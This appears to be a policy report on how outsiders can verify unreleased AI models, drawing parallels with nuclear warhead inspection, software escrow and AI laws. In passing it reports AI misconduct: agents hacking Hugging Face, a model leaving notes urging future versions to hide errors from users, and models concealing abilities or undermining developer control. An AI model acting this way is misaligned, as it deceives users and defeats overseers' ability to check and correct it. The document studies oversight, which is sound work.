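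Electronics have made inspection equipment harder to verify. One American information barrier used a computer running Windows XP. Kowitt and colleagues explain that a modern chip may contain millions of parts too small to see with X-ray imaging, so nobody can confirm that it contains only the declared circuits. Under earlier missile treaties, inspectors brought their own equipment, but Seager expected the host to supply it for warheads. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) describes how a Russian weapons laboratory evaluated Sandia's sealed processor and then developed its own.

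Researchers have responded by simplifying the electronics. Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s, whose processor has 4,237 transistors. Its makers could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet designed. Kowitt and colleagues removed digital electronics. Their barrier has about 500 ordinary components, each around a centimetre in size, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal.

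The inspection works by timing neutrons. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of one particular energy, which would otherwise reach the detector about 56 millionths of a second after each pulse. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive around then and those that arrive in a later period, when uranium absorbs few. The inspector sees both counts and calculates their ratio, which was 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for a depleted-uranium fake, a gap of six times the measurement uncertainty. An extra uranium foil, whose thickness only the host knows, hides how much the warhead itself contributed to the ratio.

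| Trial | What they measured | Main result | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET, 1990s | Real warheads and components | American agencies used it in exercises | Use between rival states |
| Philippe and colleagues, 2016 | Steel and aluminium cubes | Clearly caught three of four fakes; the fourth was borderline | Nuclear material; more than one angle |
| Kütt and Glaser, 2019 | Small cobalt and caesium sources | Told the two set-ups apart in two to three minutes | Nuclear material; a check of the old chip itself |
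| Kowitt and colleagues, 2026 | Uranium plates | Told enriched from depleted uranium | Plutonium; fakes with the right material in the wrong shape |

To guard against rigged equipment, Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply *n* copies of the device and the host destructively examine all but two. They put the chance that rigged equipment gets through at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. This is the chance that both surviving copies are rigged if the inspectors tampered with exactly two. If one rigged copy were enough to steal the secret, a single rigged copy among ten would survive one time in five.

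Even friendly countries found the process difficult. In an exercise in 2010 and 2011, American and British staff played the host and the inspectors at a warhead dismantling. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the inspectors didn't expect to justify their decisions about which equipment to trust, while the host expected an equal say because a mistaken rejection would make it look as if it were cheating. The inspectors found the host's questions controlling, and the host doubted their sincerity when they refused to answer. Any agreement on auditing a model would need to settle who may reject equipment, and on what grounds, before anyone installs it.

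Cankaya proposes separate clusters because he takes the failure of shared electronics as a reason not to try them for AI. Simplifying the whole machine wouldn't work either, since a computer as simple as an Apple IIe can't run a trillion-weight model. But the 15 components suggest a more modest aim, to physically separate the part that touches secrets from the part that reports to the outside, and to make the reporting part simple enough to take apart. His optical splitters and one-way links already do some of this.

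### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site of some suspicious tremors. Each visit would also give them an opportunity to spy. The two governments also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

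Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year, ten of them secret tests, and the inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. With a single secret test, the chances would be 3% and 7%. These figures show how much four more visits would help, but not how much doubt a government should accept. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, argues that the choices of three and seven visits were both political judgements. The 3,000 daily checks in Cankaya's system would also be a political judgement, as would the number of times a year that a verifier may open an escrowed model.

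The article also argues that the problem reinforces itself in AI. Providing more assurance exposes more secrets, while hiding those secrets leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more assurance. Better AI tools make this worse because they help an inspector both detect cheating and draw conclusions from harmless-looking reports. A series of brief reports on chip use, combined with power consumption, satellite images and job adverts, might reveal when a laboratory is about to finish a model. The inspected country also has to consider what a rival could learn from the stored reports with the tools available in ten years.

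Some warhead inspection schemes let inspectors take only a single number from each X-ray measurement, because one number reveals almost nothing about an object's shape. In a simulation, Fichtlscherer and colleagues combined 1,030 such numbers, each with 1% noise, and reconstructed the layers inside a sphere with up to three shells. They assumed a round object with a known centre and left out the secret foil that a real inspection would use, so the result doesn't show that the schemes would fail in practice. Still, it gives the parties a reason to limit the total number of readings as well as the size of each one.

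The *War on the Rocks* article proposes letting the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but concedes that nobody knows whether this is achievable against a hostile state. Cankaya's system partly allows this because the developer sees every outgoing message. The developer can also release messages in batches or at random times to hide when its chips were busy. The daily number of fingerprints would still show roughly how much traffic the data centre handled, unless the developer added dummy traffic.

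Reciprocity limits how much either side asks for. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon et al., 2024) ranks possible measures for tracking warheads by how intrusive they are. In the foreword, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations for New START, points out that American bases would have to accept any inspections the United States imposed on Russian ones. Similarly, an American demand to run any test it liked on Chinese models would invite the same demand for Claude and GPT.

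### Source code in escrow

Companies have put software in escrow for decades. A business that buys software usually gets a version that computers can run but people can't easily read or change. The supplier keeps the readable version, the source code, as a trade secret. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the customer has a program that nobody can repair. To guard against this, the supplier deposits the source code with an escrow agent under a contract that all three parties sign.

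The escrow contract lists the conditions for release, typically the supplier's bankruptcy, its failure to maintain the software as promised, or its decision to drop the product. The customer tells the agent that a condition has been met, and the supplier has a short period in which to object. If the supplier objects, the agent normally keeps the code until an arbitrator or court decides. It is sensible for a storage company to avoid judging the dispute, but the process is slow for a customer whose systems are failing, and a verifier investigating an attack by an AI model couldn't wait that long.

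Incomplete deposits are the best-known weakness of software escrow. The escrow agent may receive source code without build instructions, without the third-party components it needs, or in an encrypted file with no password. Suppliers also forget to deposit new versions. Agents therefore sell tests, from checking that the files open to trying to build the program on a clean machine, but customers often choose the cheapest. Nobody uses the deposit in normal business, so mistakes can go unnoticed until the customer needs it.

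These failures are mostly due to neglect, since a supplier usually has little to gain from a bad deposit, but a developer with a dangerous secret model might have a lot to gain. Commercial escrow therefore supports fully testing each deposit before sealing it, and suggests that a scheme without such a test would collect many useless files even from honest companies. It provides less guidance on release, because a customer that receives source code typically may use it only to maintain its own systems, and a leak would mainly hurt the supplier. If a dangerous model leaked, it could harm people far beyond its developer, and nobody could recall it.

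### Whether inspectors read the code that was running

The UK's arrangement with Huawei is a closer parallel to inspecting a rival's AI. British phone networks used the Chinese company's equipment, and the government worried about hidden flaws or back doors. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where staff with British security clearance examined Huawei's source code. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff. From 2014 a board led by British cybersecurity officials oversaw the centre's work.

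The inspectors had the source code, but phone networks run the program that Huawei builds from it. To know that they had read the right code, they needed to build it themselves and get an identical program, a test known as binary equivalence. In its 2018 report, the oversight board said the centre couldn't yet establish this for the equipment in British networks. In 2019 it put much of the blame on Huawei's build process, which was so disorderly that the same code didn't reliably produce the same program. The centre also found serious security faults, which British officials attributed to poor engineering, not to the Chinese state.

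After eight years of access to the source code, the centre therefore still could not establish whether it was the code in use. The centre was worthwhile because it found faults that outsiders would probably have missed and gave the government evidence for its decisions. But those decisions also depended on events beyond the centre's control. In 2020 Britain ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after American sanctions threatened the company's chip supply and officials could no longer vouch for its future equipment.

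An AI model's weights are more like a finished program than its source code. Inspectors can therefore compare fingerprints to check that the deposited weights match those in use, but confirming that the weights came from the declared training is far harder than rebuilding a phone network's software, which takes hours on ordinary computers. A company that can't repeat its training exactly would be in Huawei's position, unable to prove its account even if that account were true.

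### Where a model differs from a warhead

Dismantling a warhead leaves its owner with one fewer, but deleting a model doesn't prove that its owner has given it up, because a perfect copy may exist elsewhere. Warheads also need plutonium or enriched uranium, which only a few plants produce and inspectors can weigh. A copied model needs only storage space, and chips to run on, so verifiers have to keep track of chips as arms inspectors keep track of nuclear material.

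*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", a chain of cryptographic commitments covering a warhead's whole life, parts of which the other side can later ask to check. This closely resembles Cankaya's rule that developers commit to every checkpoint. But unlike a warhead, a checkpoint can be the starting point for many fine-tuned models, so a model's passport would branch like a family tree, and a developer could cheat by leaving out a branch.

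A warhead also changes slowly. Once inspectors have confirmed that it is genuine, they can seal its container and check the seal for years. Sealing a model that researchers use would stop their work, and every update would put the template out of date.

Inspecting a warhead or an AI model can help a rival build its own, but the stakes may be less equal for AI. The United States and Russia both know how to make warheads and have accepted rough parity. The *War on the Rocks* article points out that a country with a large lead in AI might expect it to last, in which case the leader would lose more from monitoring than the country behind. The weaker side's inspectors might also learn more from glimpsing the other side's training methods.

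Warhead inspectors can do their job by confirming that an object matches a genuine warhead, without testing how powerful it is. Most AI verifiers would want to know what a model can do, and the most direct way to find out is to ask it to do something dangerous. A correct answer to a question about making a virus more infectious is itself hazardous. Grading the answers inside an enclave would keep them secret, but the verifier would have to trust the grader.

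## What governments already see of unreleased models

Since 2024, governments have tested unreleased AI models by asking companies for access, and the companies have agreed. They have done this without a treaty or an escrow agent and, apart from the enclave trials described earlier, without special hardware. Testers have therefore seen more of these models than any inspector has seen of a rival's warhead, but in most cases they have no legal right to access.

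### Tests by the American and British institutes

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests unreleased models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the center since 2024, renegotiated their deals. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, mainly to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Some of these evaluations covered unreleased models, but the published total doesn't show how many.

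Tom's Hardware described the five companies as all the major American labs, but Meta was not among them. The following month, the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. If a model refuses to discuss weapons, testers learn little about whether it could help someone make one. Specialists from other government agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

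None of this requires a company to hand over its weights, and the published descriptions of the agreements don't mention it doing so. A tester can do nearly all of it by sending questions to a special version of the model on the company's own machines. Classified testing may be an exception. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so a copy of the model presumably has to run on machines inside them. If so, some companies may already have placed weights in a government-controlled building, which would be the closest existing practice to a deposit. A developer considering escrow would care a great deal about who can read that copy and what happens to it after the test.

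The arrangement is voluntary. In May, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and bills to make it permanent hadn't passed. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August. A month later, the White House still hadn't published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders couldn't tell what the companies had agreed to.

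CAISI's independence is also in doubt. The White House forced out one director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. The center has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press reported that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Anthropic has particular reason to care, because in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its rules on autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to court. A company might let such a government query its model for a week but refuse to leave a readable copy behind. It could still accept escrow if the government held too few key shares to open the file alone.

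The UK AI Security Institute tests models in much the same way. In April 2026 it published results for Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that only about 40 organisations could use. Mythos completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. To run a test like this, the institute needs to give the model instructions and tools and watch what it does, but it doesn't need the weights. Microsoft has signed an agreement with the institute similar to its American one.

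Both institutes depend on the company to supply the right model, and the published arrangements include no way to detect that its staff are using a later checkpoint. The institutes could fix part of this with little effort by asking for a fingerprint of the tested file, computed while a tester watched. If an incident later raised questions about the model, investigators could at least check whether they had the file the institute tested.

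### What each level of access lets a tester find

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three access levels and matches them to the wording of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which requires "appropriate" access for outside testers without defining the term.

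| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit | Matching phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internals, such as word probabilities | Substantial | A model with much greater abilities than the last | "The state of the art" |
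| AL3, white-box | All the internals, plus the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

Black-box testing can find dangerous abilities, ways around the safeguards, and some kinds of bad behaviour. Its main weakness is that it can miss rare answers. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance, each time it is asked, of giving a particular ten-token instruction that completes a dangerous recipe. By the same formula as for random checks of a data centre's records, a tester who asks 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing the instruction, and needs to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance.

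With grey-box access, the tester can read the probabilities directly. If the model gives each of the ten tokens a probability of about 0.5, the whole instruction has a probability of 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The tester learns this from a single pass, but must repeat the calculation for each different wording of a dangerous answer.

White-box access helps testers find abilities that a model hides. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because its safety training makes it refuse, or because it has recognised the test. With white-box access, testers can train the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether the ability appears suspiciously fast, or examine its internal state for signs that it is holding back. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access mainly to reduce false negatives, where a tester misses a dangerous ability. More time and information should also reduce false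 alarms.

Deeper access also exposes more of the company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that a tester can work out details of a model's design from word probabilities alone. A model might score 200,000 candidate tokens at each step, but calculate all the scores from an internal list of 10,000 numbers. The sets of scores can then vary in only 10,000 independent ways. A tester who collects slightly more than 10,000 complete sets and checks how many are independent can learn the length of the internal list, which the company may regard as a trade secret. Returning only the few highest scores, or adding a little noise, makes this harder but also makes the probabilities less useful to an honest tester.

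Even white-box access doesn't require handing over a copy, because a company can build an interface through which testers run approved analyses on the model's internals without seeing the weights. A deposit therefore adds less to testing before release than one might expect, but it is more useful afterwards. Charnock and colleagues want testers to keep access to the same model after the company replaces it, so that others can repeat the test and the company can't publish only its best results. If the company switched off its interface, a sealed copy in escrow would still exist.

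Time may currently limit testers more than depth of access does. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, and the UK institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is enough time to run existing tests but hardly enough to design new ones. Charnock and colleagues rate access time on a scale from no access before release to more than 20 working days.

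### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026 the companies have promised private evaluators much deeper access than they have publicly offered governments. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this with "employee-like access". Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They called for evaluators to have full editorial control, do no significant business with the companies, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

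The case for placing evaluators inside AI companies is strongest for unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, because such problems arise much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only staff are using it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Inspectors given only the finished model might miss this kind of episode, which is an argument for also keeping the intermediate checkpoints.

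Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, an American non-profit that measures what frontier models can do. Six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover.

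Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also due to work as an evaluator.

OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). The table shows how the arrangements differ.

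| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most systems open to Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | No access to model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models, intermediate checkpoints, relevant training data | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
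| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one that only staff use | May not publish results about internal-only models |

METR's work on the reinforcement learning run is the most interesting entry for the four authenticity questions. OpenAI seems to have made most of its recent progress through reinforcement learning, which nobody has shown how to verify by replay. METR will question checkpoints from different points in the run, read what the model wrote during training, and choose its own lines of inquiry within the agreed limits. It won't replay the run. If OpenAI had swapped in a tamer model, it would have to invent a consistent set of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, which is much harder than swapping one file. However,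 OpenAI still controls every system from which METR gets its evidence.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to undermine OpenAI's control, that demanding tests don't provoke the models to do so, that they haven't done so during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. The claim about internal use concerns models that outsiders otherwise can't examine.

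OpenAI can withhold information because of security, technical difficulty or trade secrecy, but not simply because it looks bad. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and it can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

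Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December, and Transluce takes no payment. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report. The public version will leave out everything Transluce found in the internal-only model, so nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation will be able to read the findings that required inside access.

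The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is to its credit, but the AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would probably not count Goodfire as an independent evaluator.

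### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR's first large report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows what deep access can produce. It belongs to an older project, separate from the work of the six embedded staff. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report covers three recent unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Outsiders had no other independent account of these models.

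METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, so the trend in scores is better evidence. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

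No outsider could have caught that by questioning a released model, but readers have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the danger METR was worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). His argument is reasonable, but a company with something embarrassing to hide would make the same one. A second verifier with access to the unredacted evidence could tell whether Anthropic had something to hide.

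McCandlish describes giving METR benchmark scores for the unreleased models, so a good part of the evidence was Anthropic's own measurements. A smaller, easily solved problem is that METR used codenames supplied by Anthropic, and understands that the company uses different ones internally. If Anthropic later showed a regulator a file and called it Model 3, the regulator would have only Anthropic's word that it was the same model. A 64-character fingerprint of each model's file, listed beside its codename, would have let the regulator check this without revealing any trade secret.

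### What the law reaches

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The example cluster of ten thousand chips would reach it eleven and a half days into its 100-day run. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on such models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access through an interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

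These powers mostly don't cover unreleased models, because the Act regulates models that companies place on the European market. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its preamble also exempts a company's own model when the company uses it purely for internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission's powers therefore probably wouldn't cover GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before release.

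The meaning of "essential" can be disputed. If an unreleased model writes much of the code for a product that Europeans buy, or helps to train it, a regulator could claim that the internal use is essential to the product. METR's findings about Anthropic would support that claim. The company would answer that a tool used to build a product isn't part of providing it, and that the exemption would otherwise mean very little for an AI company. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, so the question remains open.

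California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those internal risks, every three months by default. The example run of 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP would fall just below the threshold. But California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so post-training that used about 16% as much compute as the original run would bring the model under the law.

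The state gets a summary written by the company, but not the model, a fingerprint of it or a right to test it. If officials suspect a summary is false, the state can sue, and a lawsuit may give it access to more than the statute does. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company in an American lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can order it to let the other side's experts examine that evidence under a secrecy order. The evidence could well include the checkpoints behind an attack. This would work like a deposit that begins after the damage, and only if the company had not already deleted the files as a matter of routine.

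New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November. Officials can use the register to see which companies to ask about secret models, but it doesn't list the models.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to file with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Officials can inspect a service, and the company must then explain its training data and algorithms and provide technical help. No American regulator has such broad power to inspect AI. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory does not have to file for a model it keeps for its own researchers.

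Of these texts, only an American bill lists model weights among the things a developer would have to hand over on request. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and Congress hasn't enacted it. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to provide whatever the programme needed, and the bill's examples also include code and training data. Deploying a system without complying would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

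The bill would therefore allow the government to demand a readable copy, the most revealing form of deposit, but it wouldn't require one for every model. The Department of Energy has relevant experience, since its laboratories built the CIVET and TRIS devices for inspecting warheads and are used to guarding secrets. The bill applies less clearly to unreleased models. Its penalty is for deployment, which means providing a system to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company that kept a model entirely in-house could argue that the penalty didn't apply.

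| Law or bill | Status | Threshold | Does it reach a model never released? | What the authority gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Mostly not | Notification, documents, access for tests on request |
| California | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP, with most duties above $500 million revenue | Yes | Developer's summaries of risks from internal use |
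| New York | Takes effect January 2027 | Large developers | Registration covers the company, not each model | The developer's registration |
| China | In force since August 2023 | None based on compute; depends on a public service | No | Filing, security assessment, help with inspections |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Not enacted | 10^26 FLOP | Unclear | Code, data and weights on request |

The thresholds in the three American texts and the EU Act are 10 to 100 times the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the MIRI treaty draft. They cover only the few richest developers, which makes sense for paperwork. A regulator who wanted fingerprints of every dangerous model would have to lower the threshold each year, for the reasons given earlier.

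### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI present their embedded evaluators as partly fulfilling that promise. The accord is voluntary, and the companies choose their own evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions. At OpenAI, the full version of Transluce's report goes only to a committee of the company's parent foundation. A government that wanted to strengthen the accord could start by requiring that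 an official receive the unredacted reports.

Foreign bodies already test American models by invitation. Anthropic let the UK institute examine Mythos, and Google agreed to let Singapore's institute question Gemini inside an enclave. The European Commission is the closest thing to a foreign inspectorate because it has a legal right to demand access to an American company's model, but in practice this covers only models that the company sells in Europe. Chinese regulators could inspect an American service offered to the public in mainland China, but the leading American companies don't offer their models there.

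The United States and China have gone only as far as talking. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls simply the AI dialogue. A further exchange is due by November. As announced, neither the channel nor the dialogue gives the two countries a right to inspect anything or involves registering or depositing a model. The channel is still useful, because if an American model broke into Chinese computers, Beijing could ask Washington about it within hours. Washington could then ask the company, but neither government could independently check the company's answer.
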